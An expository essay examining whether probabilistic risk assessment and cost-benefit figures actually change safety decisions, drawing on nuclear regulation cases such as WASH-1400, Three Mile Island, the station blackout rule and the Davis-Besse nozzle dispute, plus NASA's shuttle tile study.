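# Whether explicit risk quantification changes safety decisions in practice

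## What it means for a risk number to change a decision

Explicit risk quantification means stating the probability of a harm, its size, or both as numbers before deciding what to do about it. Nuclear regulators have worked with such numbers since the 1970s. Chemical companies, offshore operators, railways and space agencies use them too, and government departments estimate how many deaths a new rule would prevent. Supporters expect decision-makers to use the numbers to direct money to the measures that reduce risk most. Critics suspect that people decide on other grounds and add the figures afterwards. Both are claims about cause and effect, and there is less evidence on either side than one might expect after fifty years of practice. Most of it comes from probabilistic risk assessment, the British "ALARP" duty, and the cost-benefit analysis of regulations.

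### Where the numbers come from

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which many industries call quantitative risk assessment, is a model that combines the probabilities of component failures and human errors into the probability of an accident. *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) lists the three questions it answers: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Analysts start from an outcome they want to avoid, list the disturbances that could lead to it, and trace the sequences of failures in between. They estimate the probability of each sequence from operating experience, or from expert judgement where there is none, and rank the sequences by expected frequency.

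Analysts use diagrams such as fault trees to estimate how often an accident will happen. Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in ten years on average, and a backup system must then start. The backup fails if both of its pumps fail or if their shared power supply fails. Each pump fails one time in 100, and the power supply one time in 1,000. If the pumps fail independently, both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Adding the power supply's failure probability gives 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011 for the whole backup (the overlap is too small to matter). Multiplying by 0.1 losses of cooling a year gives 0.00011 accidents a year, or about one in 9,000 years. If the accident damages the nuclear fuel, this figure is the core damage frequency.

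The same arithmetic helps an engineer choose what to fix. A third pump would lower the accident frequency by 9 percent, while a spare power supply that fails one time in 100 would lower it by 90 percent. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as a technician making the same mistake on both, the accident frequency nearly doubles.

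Under British law, whoever is responsible for a hazard must reduce its risk to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is in gross disproportion to its benefit, meaning that it exceeds the benefit by a wide margin. A company can argue that it has met this duty by presenting a PRA and a price for each measure, or by pointing to established good practice without stating a probability.

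Cost-benefit analysis compares a rule's costs with its benefits, both in money where possible. To count lives, an agency multiplies the expected number of deaths prevented by the value of a statistical life, which is the amount it assigns to preventing one expected death. At an illustrative $10 million, preventing five deaths counts as a $50 million benefit. President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 required US executive agencies to analyse major rules in this way and the White House budget office to check the analyses. In *What's an Impact Assessment to Do?*, Dunlop, Radaelli and Russel (2010) explain that the requirement helps the president control agencies, because an agency knows more about its rules than the president does and a published analysis reduces that advantage. European governments later adopted cost-benefit analysis without the courts and oversight bodies that surround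 it in the United States, and were less keen to quantify risk.

### The counterfactual test

A risk number changed a decision if the decision would have been different without the number. Showing that decisions agree with the numbers is not enough to establish this.

Suppose a chemical company's safety board is considering ten proposals. Before seeing any analysis, its members would approve proposals A to F and reject G to J. Analysts then calculate a ratio of benefit to cost for each proposal, which is above one for A to E and below one for F to J. The board rejects F, keeps its other nine choices, and publishes its minutes. A reader of the minutes would see that all ten decisions match the ratios, even though the ratios changed only the decision on F.

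The minutes would look the same whether the board had no opinion beforehand and used the ratios to decide all ten proposals, or the board chose first and the analysts then worked backwards to ratios that fitted. In the second case, the numbers changed nothing. The count of changed decisions also doesn't measure their importance, since proposal F may have been the most expensive item on the list. Some effects never reach the minutes. For example, an engineer who knows how the board treats low ratios may decide not to submit an eleventh proposal.

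A decision made "without the number" could be one made with no analysis, or one made after the same careful search for failures but with no probabilities attached. An engineer who drew the fault tree above but left out the probabilities could still have noticed that both pumps depend on one power supply. If that engineer then ordered a spare, the analysis would have changed the decision without a number. Much of the dispute over PRA comes from people making different comparisons. A number can also change a decision for the worse. If the ratio for F was wrong, the board made the plant less safe by following it.

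### Settling, learning and justifying

People use risk numbers in at least three ways. They use a number to settle a decision, learn about the system from it, or cite it to support a decision they have already made. Researchers drew much the same distinctions between instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use in the 1970s, when the US government was paying for many evaluations of its social programmes and officials were ignoring most of them.

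This vocabulary is associated with Carol Weiss, an American evaluation researcher, but several people developed it. Alkin and King (2016), in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, trace instrumental and conceptual use to Robert Rich and symbolic use to Karin Knorr, both writing in 1977. Weiss developed conceptual use into "enlightenment", in which research gradually alters how officials see a problem, and went on to distinguish seven meanings of use in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979). Donald Pelz, writing in the same period, came close to the counterfactual test. For Pelz, use is instrumental when evidence persuades someone to take option A rather than B. If the person has already chosen B, use is conceptual when the evidence strengthens their belief in that choice, and symbolic when it helps to justify B to a committee or the public. Pelz added that the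 boundaries between these uses blur.

Instrumental use seems to be the exception. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to her fellow evaluators, Weiss said that things usually go on much as they would have without the evaluation. One reason was that many decisions are not made at any one moment. People in different offices take small steps that each close off some options, and no one recognises a decision until afterwards. Weiss thought that a study rarely redirects the programme it examined, but that research has considerable influence more slowly, as officials come to take general ideas from many studies for granted. Similarly, a PRA could lead to no change at the plant it describes but to a different design for the next one, and a researcher who checked only the first plant would miss the effect.

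Symbolic use of a risk number can pass the counterfactual test, although it appears to fail by definition. Dunlop and colleagues describe an assessment on environment and health that the environment department used in disputes inside the European Commission. The department was politically weak and often lost to stronger ones, and the assessment let it defend its choices more convincingly. Its officials may have used the numbers only to justify what they already wanted, but the numbers still changed the outcome if the department won an argument it would otherwise have lost.

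Dunlop and colleagues also tried to count such uses, in 32 case studies of British and EU impact assessments. They found symbolic use in 17 cases, political use in 13, instrumental learning in 12 (and weakly in one more) and dialogue with stakeholders in 5. Several assessments fell into more than one group. Officials assessed a British lottery bill to get it ministerial clearance, while the assessment of the EU's sugar reform shaped the policy. The sample is made up of cases that earlier projects happened to write up, and many have little to do with safety, so the proportions are at best a hint of what to expect from risk numbers.

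### What each kind of evidence can show

With hundreds of decisions and a number for each, a researcher can test whether measures with better numbers were more likely to go ahead. This kind of statistical study can show a general pattern, which a single case cannot. But staff who favour a rule may both estimate its benefits generously and push it through, in which case the numbers will predict the decisions without having caused them. A weak correlation can also understate the numbers' influence, because proposals that were dropped early because of their numbers never enter the data. *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008* evaluates proposed rules instead of final ones partly because analysis is most likely to affect a decision early. Many such studies also rely on scorecards. Dunlop and colleagues point out that a researcher who fills in a scorecard will note that an assessment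 leaves the benefits unquantified but will not ask why.

Before-and-after comparisons use the years before a quantification requirement to estimate what would have happened without it. This estimate is unreliable when other things changed in the same years. American reactor operators took up probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) around the time of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which also led to new training and equipment. If plants became safer afterwards, the timing alone is not enough to tell whether PRA or the other changes were responsible.

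An audit of a single decision can give better evidence on this point, because drafts, minutes and interviews may show what the engineers intended before they had the number and what they did next. The evidence is strongest when nobody knew of the hazard beforehand, and weaker when it depends on participants' accounts of their own reasons. Weiss observed that officials who cite studies look like good decision makers to their colleagues and the public, which gives them a motive to overstate how far analysis guided them. Hahn and Tetlock (2008), in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, also warned that academics who look back at regulations may pick the ones likely to yield a publishable finding (quoted in *Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation*). A collection of famous audits could therefore easily exaggerate the influence of numbers, or their abuse.

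In a randomised trial, a researcher gives the same case file to many people and adds the risk figure for a randomly chosen half. The other readers' decisions provide the counterfactual, so this design gives the cleanest evidence of cause. But the participants usually have no budget, no regulator to satisfy and no colleagues to persuade, and they see the number once, whereas a safety engineer might argue over it for months. A full trial on real plants is not possible. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) write in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* that checking risk estimates properly would require many copies of the same project in parallel, each operated for perhaps thirty years while someone recorded the accidents.

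### Three claims about quantified risk

Rae and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, looked for existing evidence. They searched the web for the names of risk assessment techniques paired with words such as "validation" and "effectiveness", asked on mailing lists, and followed the citations in papers that recommended the techniques. They found very little, and most of it discussed the lack of evidence. One author had written that fault trees underestimate risk, often by many orders of magnitude, but the source cited for this was a hypothetical remark.

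They sorted the arguments for PRA into three claims, from strongest to weakest. The real-world accuracy claim is that the total risk estimate is accurate enough to support correct decisions, such as whether a system meets a limit. The closer the estimate is to the limit, the more accurate it must be. In their example, an aircraft system may have at most one dangerous fault per million flight hours, and the analysts estimate 0.8. An underestimate of more than 0.2 per million could then let an unsafe system pass.

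Rae and colleagues conclude that the accuracy claim is false. An accurate method would give similar answers when different people applied it, but in exercises where several teams assessed the same plant, their answers differed by orders of magnitude. Operating experience does little to correct the estimates. Suppose analysts predict one accident in a million years and the true rate is one in 10,000 years. The plant would still have a 99.6 percent chance of running for forty years without the accident, so a clean record over that time would be almost no evidence that the analysts were right.

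The next claim, cost-effective usefulness, is that a PRA improves safety measurably more than similar work without numbers would. This is the counterfactual test with the stricter comparison, and Rae and colleagues judge the claim "unsupported". Practitioners report that quantifying helped them, but nobody has compared them with a control group. Nobody has refuted the claim either, and Rae and colleagues regard it as the strongest one still open to a defender of PRA. The last claim, mere usefulness, is that PRA does some good, though perhaps no more than the alternatives. They find this plausible but of little help, because PRA is slow and expensive, and spending money on a technique with a poor return can leave a safety programme worse off overall. They still believe that PRA, done well, probably helps people design safer systems, but acknowledge that they cannot show it.

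A risk analysis can be useful even when its total is inaccurate. In the cooling example, doubling every input raises the accident frequency more than fourfold, from 0.00011 to 0.00048 a year, so a reactor that had met a limit of 0.0002 would now fail it. But the power supply still accounts for over 80 percent of the backup's failures, so an engineer would still buy the spare.

### Apostolakis's defence

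Apostolakis had taken roughly this position a decade earlier, in a 2004 article in *Risk Analysis*. An MIT professor and a member of the committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reactor safety, he was answering critics in the press and in citizen groups, but he did not defend the bottom-line figure. He argued that analysts perform PRAs to understand how a system can fail and which failures matter most, and that only results that give engineers this kind of insight have any chance of influencing what they do.

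He argues that traditional safety engineers also rely on probabilities but leave them unstated. They add a redundant pump or a wider margin without knowing how much it helps. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) covers thousands of scenarios in which several things fail at once, far more than traditional methods do. For the space shuttle's auxiliary power units, engineers using a traditional method had identified 313 scenarios and put 106 on a list of critical items. In a PRA, 20 scenarios accounted for 99 percent of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of those were not on the list. During construction of the Tooele chemical weapons incinerator in Utah, analysts found that the main risk to workers was a build-up of vapour that could ignite in a furnace airlock. The project then added a vent and limited how long items could stay in the airlock.

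Apostolakis argued that uncertainty is no reason to reject such estimates, because it exists whether or not anyone quantifies it. He conceded that PRAs handle some things badly or omit them, including operators' errors during an accident, software failures and a poor safety culture. He therefore insisted on independent peer review and on "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based" decisions, so that the number is one input and traditional requirements stay in force.

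That last condition guards against the method's errors, but it also limits how much the numbers can change decisions. Apostolakis accepted influence on decisions as the right standard, and he said NASA had done "very little, if anything" with its shuttle estimates. His examples also depend on quantification to different degrees. Nobody could have cut the shuttle's list from 106 scenarios to 20 without probabilities, but a careful engineer with no figures might have found the airlock problem, though perhaps not its rank among the risks to workers.

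Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, still found much less research on whether such analyses are valid than their wide use calls for. Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, accept that independent analysts' results can differ by orders of magnitude, but conclude that the method can do better if analysts put in the effort, above all by stating their uncertainties. Practitioners also disagree. Apostolakis wrote that he had seen PRA improve nuclear safety at first hand. Miller (2022), an engineer who had spent years making decisions with quantified risk and cost-benefit analysis, reviewed every past project and concluded that the risk assessments had taught nothing. Neither had a comparison set of projects analysed without numbers.

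## How risk models exposed hazards that engineers had underrated

Apostolakis valued probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) because engineers can use it to identify which failures matter most. The best-documented attempt to use it this way comes from American nuclear power, where regulators relied on judgement for decades before they had a ranking of failures to compare it with.

In the 1950s and 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) required designers to protect a reactor against "design-basis accidents", a list of events that engineers judged credible. The most demanding was the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe. Designers could not use the list to compare these events by how often they might lead to a meltdown.

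Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lets analysts rank accident sequences by frequency and check the ranking against where engineers have concentrated their effort. Suppose, for illustration, that a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and that emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. That sequence melts the core once in a million years. A small leak occurs once in 1,000 years, and cooling then fails five times in 100 because the control-room staff must diagnose the leak themselves. That sequence melts the core once in 20,000 years, fifty times as often. Halving the cooling failure rate after a large break would prevent one meltdown in two million years, while cutting the rate after a small leak by only a tenth would prevent one in 200,000 years. Engineers who had concentrated on the large pipe would have prevented more meltdowns by working on the small leak.

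### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957, a study for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The agency polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). Some experts refused to give a figure because they thought the probability was unknowable. In 1972, the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to calculate the probability using fault trees. AEC leaders hoped the result would reassure the public and supersede the 1957 study.

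The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) appeared in draft in August 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC, published the final version in October 1975. The study estimated the chance of a meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), almost sixty times higher than the one in a million that officials had expected it to confirm. Much of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause, while the large pipe break mattered less than people had thought. Another important sequence was a "station blackout", in which a plant loses both grid power and its own backup generators.

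Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, explains why a small leak can be harder to handle than a large one. A large break quickly lowers the pressure in the reactor, and automatic systems can then flood the core using high-volume, low-pressure pumps. After a small leak the pressure stays high, so the core needs a different set of pumps, which the control-room operators have to manage.

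The AEC had paid for reassurance, so the ranking is hard to dismiss as made to fit a choice. The executive summary is easier to criticise, because it put well-measured risks next to Rasmussen's very uncertain ones with too little warning of the difference. It grew out of a section that AEC commissioner James Ramey had added to compare reactor accidents with everyday risks such as flying.

After complaints in Congress, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In September 1978 they endorsed its methods and agreed that regulators had neglected small leaks and human error. But they concluded that the team had understated its uncertainties, had not dealt properly with earthquakes and fires, and had claimed too much in its summary. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and warned against using the absolute risk figures uncritically.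 Like Apostolakis later, the reviewers had more confidence in the study's findings about accident sequences than in its estimate of total risk.

### Whether the number or the accident changed practice

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a pump failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, causing a small leak. Ambiguous instruments led the operators to believe that the valve had closed, so they shut down pumps that the core needed, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified this kind of accident but not this sequence. They had analysed a reactor of a different make, and their model did not include operators turning off pumps because they had misread an instrument.

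*The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC's historian, says that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) had been dead "for two months" when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Commissions that investigated the accident called for more of it. By 1982 the NRC's chairman considered PRA important for licensing, new reactor designs and deciding what to inspect.

The Three Mile Island accident probably did more than the risk study to change practice on small leaks and operator error. The study's ranking of these hazards had been public for more than four years before the accident. In 1975 Saul Levine, who directed the study with Rasmussen, compared its findings with the NRC's rules and judged some of the rules too strict and others too weak. Yet Wellock dates the use of the study's insights in regulation to the years after Three Mile Island. Regulators also respond to accidents when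 they have no PRA to guide them. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 fundamentally changed how the NRC handled fire protection.

Station blackout is a better test of whether risk estimates influenced regulation, because the accident at Three Mile Island was not a blackout. The NRC declared blackout an "unresolved safety issue" in 1980 but did not issue a rule until 1988, thirteen years after the Reactor Safety Study. The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* (2003) traces the technical case for the rule to that study, along with operating experience and further reliability analyses. The accident probably gave PRA the credibility it needed, and PRA then drew attention to a hazard that the accident had not revealed.

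### The station blackout rule

The rule required every plant to show that it could keep its core cooled for a set time without alternating-current power. That time depended on how many backup generators the plant had, how reliable they were, how often the site lost grid power and how long it took to restore, so plants at higher risk had to do more. The rule is the best before-and-after case in reactor regulation because its requirements varied with risk and the NRC had recorded in advance what it expected to gain and spend.

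| | Before the rule | Expected afterwards | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average core damage frequency from blackout, per reactor-year | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fall in that frequency | – | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Reactors at 5 × 10⁻⁵ or above | 23 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 1 of 108 |
| Reactors that needed modifications | – | 39 | 72 |
| Total cost | – | $61.5 million | $237 million |

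Core damage frequency fell slightly more than forecast, but both the "before" and "after" figures are estimates. NRC staff calculated the "before" figure in the 1980s from each plant's main risk factors and the probabilistic risk assessments available at the time. The "after" figure comes mostly from models that the plants' owners built in the early 1990s, so some of the fall may reflect the change of model. Owners of eight plants also appear to have assumed that grid failures were 2 to 39 times rarer than their own records implied.

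Grid failures also became less common. The NRC's figures add up to about 0.11 a year for 1968–1985 and 0.05 a year for 1980–1996. An owner who put recent data into a model would have obtained a lower blackout risk even without the rule. The accident record can't show whether the rule reduced the risk either, because across 100 reactors, a fall of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year would prevent only one accident in about 300 years.

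Diesel generators can be tested, so gains in their reliability can be measured more directly. Before the rule, 11 of 78 plants in a survey had generators that worked less than 95 percent of the time on average, and only 11 had a formal programme to keep them reliable. Afterwards every plant had a programme, and 3 of 102 fell below 95 percent. But a national laboratory in Idaho analysed generator performance from 1987 to 1998 and found no trend from year to year, as there should have been if the rule had made generators steadily more reliable. The improvement may have come earlier, while owners were expecting a rule, or the survey and the later data may not be comparable.

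Ordinary tests can also overstate a generator's reliability. At two plants, the owners calculated a reliability of at least 99 percent from their last 100 tests and emergency starts. The laboratory counted only those that resembled a real loss of power, and its figures were 5 to 7 percentage points lower.

Maintenance also matters, because a generator under repair cannot start. Owners of 44 plants had promised 97.5 percent reliability. About 36 of those plants achieved it excluding maintenance time while the reactor was running, but only 8 did including that time. The NRC calculated that a drop in reliability from 97.5 to 95 percent could raise the yearly core damage frequency by 1 × 10⁻⁵ or more at about 60 plants. An increase of 1 × 10⁻⁵ is nearly a third of the average reduction from the rule.

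The clearest physical evidence comes from Turkey Point in Florida, where the owner added two diesel generators because of the rule. Hurricane Andrew cut the plant off from the grid in August 1992, and several days later one of its two older generators stopped for two and a half hours. Without the new generators, the other older one would have had to carry 19 percent more than its rated load, and NRC staff concluded that it would probably have failed. The plant would then have had no alternating-current power until the first generator restarted. The core might still have avoided melting, since the NRC had assumed that every plant could already cope without that power for at least two hours, but there would have been little time to spare.

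Costs came to almost four times the forecast, mainly because owners spent about $174 million on 19 extra power supplies, when NRC staff had expected them to buy none. An extra generator let an owner take the others out of service for longer without shutting down the reactor, and the NRC valued this flexibility at about $50 million. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, a new generator cost $9.07 million and the owner expected it to save $5.25 million. Because the expected savings covered only a little over half the price, the rule still appears to have influenced the purchase. But part of the reduction in risk came from a commercial decision.

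In *Response to Staff Requirements Memorandum of May 28, 1997*, Callan (1997), the NRC's executive director for operations, calculated whether the expense had been worthwhile. Callan assumed that a blackout accident would cause about 2 million person-rem, a measure of the radiation dose to a whole population, and that the yearly probability of one had fallen by 2 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the two gives 40 person-rem avoided per reactor per year. At a yearly cost of $190,000 per reactor, each person-rem cost $4,750 to avoid, less than the estimated benefit of $5,500. The cost per person-rem was under $1,000 at more than 70 percent of reactors, but above $22,000 at the 14 reactors that each cost over $10 million. However, Callan applied the same fall in risk to every reactor, and the plants that bought new generators probably gained more than most.

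### The Individual Plant Examinations

In November 1988 the NRC asked the owner of every plant to do an Individual Plant Examination, a systematic search for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. The NRC wanted to find problems that owners could fix cheaply. Rasmussen's team had studied only two reactors, so the examinations were a much broader test of whether risk models reveal hazards that people have missed.

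Camp's *Perspectives on plant vulnerabilities & other plant and containment improvements* reports that owners of only 20 percent of plants said they had found "vulnerabilities", but most owners proposed improvements anyway. The NRC had never defined the word. Some owners reserved it for a group of accident sequences with a combined frequency above one in 10,000 years, or for a group that made up more than half of the plant's total. Owners of about a third of the plants gave no specific definition. The 20 percent figure therefore reflects how owners used the word more than how many hazards they found.

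There is less evidence that owners made improvements than that they proposed them. When NRC staff reviewed the examinations in 1996, they listed the improvements each owner had implemented, but only up to the date it submitted its study. According to Callan, the agency was still planning in August 1997 to check whether owners had completed the actions they had described. Counting proposals would overstate the programme's effect if owners later dropped some of them, while counting the improvements implemented by submission would leave out any finished afterwards.

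The quality of the models varied too. By March 1996 the NRC had finished reviewing 45 of the 75 submissions and could not conclude that three of them, for the Dresden, Quad Cities and Zion plants in Illinois, had served their purpose. Taylor (1996), in *Status of the IPE and IPEEE Programs*, notes that the analysts for Susquehanna in Pennsylvania had left out common-cause failures, which made its diesel generators look more reliable.

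### The space shuttle's heat tiles

NASA provides a case outside nuclear power. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the agency approached Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, to study some part of the shuttle. She expected NASA to work hard on the seals that had failed on Challenger, so she chose the tiles that protect the shuttle from the heat of re-entry, hoping to "get the next one" (Ruvinsky 2003, *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality*).

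*Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, 1994) divides the shuttle's surface into zones and estimates four probabilities for each: that a tile would come off, because debris hit it or its bond was poor; that neighbouring tiles would follow; that heat would burn through the exposed patch; and that a critical system would fail as a result. A tile that comes off easily may matter little if nothing vital lies behind it, which an inspector cannot tell from the bond alone.

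The two analysts found that 15 percent of the tiles accounted for 85 percent of the risk, according to *Space shuttle risk assessment again available from Operations Research Association* (2003), a release from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. By those figures, the average tile in that 15 percent carried about 32 times the risk of the average tile among the rest.

NASA received the report in December 1990, and managers at Kennedy Space Center responded with special testing of some zones of tiles, according to Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003). This is instrumental use, since the analysis affected testing, although the account comes from the magazine of Paté-Cornell's own university. The report had also identified insulation foam falling from the fuel tank as a threat to the tiles. Foam was still falling twelve years later, when a piece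 struck Columbia during launch and the shuttle broke up on re-entry. Investigators found that the foam had broken a carbon panel on the edge of the wing, not a tile. As at Three Mile Island, the analysts had identified the hazard without predicting the exact failure.

### Could engineers have found the same hazards without numbers?

By 1975, engineers already knew about small leaks and power failures. Loss of grid power was on the list of design-basis accidents, and in the 1960s the reactor manufacturer General Electric had warned that the AEC's list overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents. Engineers could have found much of the rest by drawing the fault trees without the probabilities. According to NRC's history, fault trees were good at uncovering unexpected weaknesses, but estimates of the odds of a meltdown were realistic only if analysts had enough data and imagination.

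Without numbers, engineers can identify a hazard more easily than they can rank it. Regulation stayed centred on the large pipe break after General Electric's warning, and nobody could show from a list of credible events that this should change. Ranking also helps engineers find cheap fixes. At the Monticello plant in Minnesota, a procedure for disconnecting less important equipment from the batteries during a blackout lowered the estimated core damage frequency by 17 percent. At Turkey Point, two new diesel generators lowered it by 20 percent. The plants differ, so the percentages do not directly compare the two measures, but an engineer without a model would have had little reason to expect such similar reductions.

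A rough estimate can expose a hazard without a full PRA. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's reactor safety committee, considered what would happen if the emergency shutdown system failed during a routine disturbance. Each plant had about one such disturbance a year, and Epler estimated that the system failed about once in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 reactors, that would mean about one such failure a year. General Electric made a more elaborate estimate that would have hidden this hazard. It put the odds below one in 400 trillion, a figure that the AEC adviser Stephen Hanauer called "nonsense".

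NRC staff thought that the improvements "may not have occurred" without the plant examination programme, but they credited its systematic analysis and did not isolate the effect of the probabilities. Taylor explains that in the programme's second stage, which covered earthquakes, fires and other external events, the NRC asked owners for only a qualitative understanding of the probabilities. One way to isolate the effect of the probabilities would be to compare what the same owners repaired after each stage. This would come closer to a control group than anything Rae and colleagues found, although cost could also explain a difference, since protecting a plant from an earthquake may cost far more than changing a procedure.

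## Numerical limits and cost tests in US reactor regulation

Owners who carried out the plant examinations could decide for themselves what counted as a vulnerability. For two other kinds of decision, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells its staff to compare a calculated figure with a fixed one. When an owner asks to relax a requirement, staff compare the resulting increase in core damage frequency with a limit. When staff want to impose a backfit, the NRC's term for a new requirement on a reactor that already has a licence, they compare its benefits with its cost. It should be easier to tell whether a number changed these decisions than others, because anyone can work out in advance which outcome the number supports.

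### The limit on added risk

Regulatory Guide 1.174 describes how NRC staff should use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) when an owner applies to change a plant's licence. The change has to comply with the regulations, keep several independent barriers between the fuel and the public ("defence in depth"), keep adequate safety margins and add little risk, and the owner has to monitor the results. Only the requirement to add little risk is numerical. Staff will consider an increase in core damage frequency of less than 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year whatever the plant's total, and an increase between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ if the total is below 10⁻⁴. They will not normally consider a larger increase.

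Suppose an owner wants to test a pump every six months instead of every three, and analysts calculate that this would add 3 × 10⁻⁶ to the plant's calculated risk. The request would meet the limit if the plant's total risk were 4 × 10⁻⁵, but not if it were 2 × 10⁻⁴.

Staff can still depart from the number. In *Qualitative Consideration of Factors in the Development of Regulatory Analyses*, Satorius (2014), the NRC's executive director for operations, quotes the guide's statement that decisions "may be based on qualitative factors" as well as on calculations. Apostolakis defended this "risk-informed" approach.

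Owners have widely used risk calculations to obtain relief from requirements. One rule lets them sort equipment by its importance to safety and apply lighter requirements to the least important items. According to the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, owners submitted 73 applications to use this rule between 2014 and September 2025. The agency had approved 67 and was reviewing six. Another programme gives owners up to 30 days to restore certain equipment, depending on a risk calculation they make at the time. The agency had approved 65 of 71 applications to join it and was reviewing the rest.

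Risk calculations affect decisions more clearly in these programmes than in most other uses of PRA, because an owner cannot get the longer repair time without one. But staff had not refused any of the applications in the report. This may be because owners apply only when they expect to succeed, or because the standard is easy to meet.

### The cost test for new requirements

The backfit rule requires the NRC to find that a new requirement would bring a "substantial increase" in protection and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs.

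The rule does not cover every new requirement. By law the NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and a court held that the agency may not consider cost in deciding what that requires, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*. Staff can also skip the cost test when making a plant comply with an existing rule. How the NRC classifies a requirement can therefore matter more than any numerical estimate. In 2012, after the Fukushima meltdowns in Japan, the NRC's five commissioners issued three orders to American plants, none of which had to pass the cost test. NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors* classes two of them as necessary for adequate protection and the third, on instruments for spent fuel pools, as an administrative exemption.

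Where the test does apply, staff calculate the health benefit of a measure as follows:

benefit = accident frequency averted × population dose × dollars per unit of dose × remaining years of operation

Analysts add the value of the property damage averted to the value of the population dose averted and compare the total with the cost. Population dose is measured in person-rem, so a thousand people who each receive one rem count the same as a million who each receive a thousandth of a rem.

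Suppose a measure would prevent one accident in 100,000 reactor-years, and the accident would expose the public to 1 million person-rem. The measure averts an average of 10 person-rem a year. At $2,000 per person-rem, the value the NRC used for many years, that is worth $20,000 a year, or $500,000 over 25 years. Staff also discount future benefits. At 3 percent a year, the 25-year total is about 17.6 times the annual benefit, or about $350,000. If the measure cost $1 million, it would fail the cost test unless it also prevented at least $650,000 of expected property damage. For equipment that makes an accident less harmful but no less likely, such as a filter, analysts multiply the accident's frequency by the dose averted.

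The limit and the cost test both favour fewer requirements when the calculated change in risk is small, because an owner can then drop a requirement under the limit and the NRC can't add one under the cost test. If all the estimates were ten times too low, the true increase from the change in pump testing would be 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the change should have failed, and some of the backfits that staff rejected would have been worth their cost.

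### Davis-Besse, 2001

The best-known dispute over the limit concerns the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit for Congress, describes how it began. Cracks had appeared at another plant in the nozzles, vertical tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would escape. The NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001 or justify waiting. Inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then agreed with FirstEnergy on a shutdown in mid-February.

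Staff had estimated that a nozzle would fail once in 50 years (2 × 10⁻² per year) and that core damage would follow about one in 370 such failures (2.7 × 10⁻³). Multiplying the two gives a core damage frequency of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, more than five times the limit of 10⁻⁵. The auditors concluded that the NRC had let the plant run at a higher risk than it generally accepts.

The NRC (2004) rejected this in its reply to the audit. It called 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ an "intermediate step" because that was the risk of running for a whole year, which nobody had considered doing. Staff had multiplied it by 0.13, since seven weeks is 0.13 of a year, and obtained an increase of "about 5 × 10⁻⁶", which is within the limit.

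This conversion is wrong, and the auditors repeated the result without correcting it. For a seven-week delay, proportion gives 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ × 7/52, or about 7 × 10⁻⁶. A result of 5 × 10⁻⁶ would correspond to a delay of less than five weeks. Elsewhere the reply gives 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ for six weeks, but proportion gives 6.2 × 10⁻⁶. All these figures are below 10⁻⁵, so the error does not affect the comparison with the limit.

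A much more important question is whether staff should have converted the figure at all. The NRC argued that without the conversion, running for seven weeks would appear as risky as running for a year. That is fair, but the conversion also allows very high risks for short periods. A reactor with a core damage frequency of one in 1,000 per year could run for three days and add only 8 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage. The NRC has a separate limit for short periods when equipment is out of service, which allows an added probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The auditors pointed out that Davis-Besse exceeded this limit too, by a factor of ten on the NRC's own figure. The agency replied that the limit applied only to equipment outages. Whether the estimate passed therefore depended on which limit applied and whether the analyst converted it.

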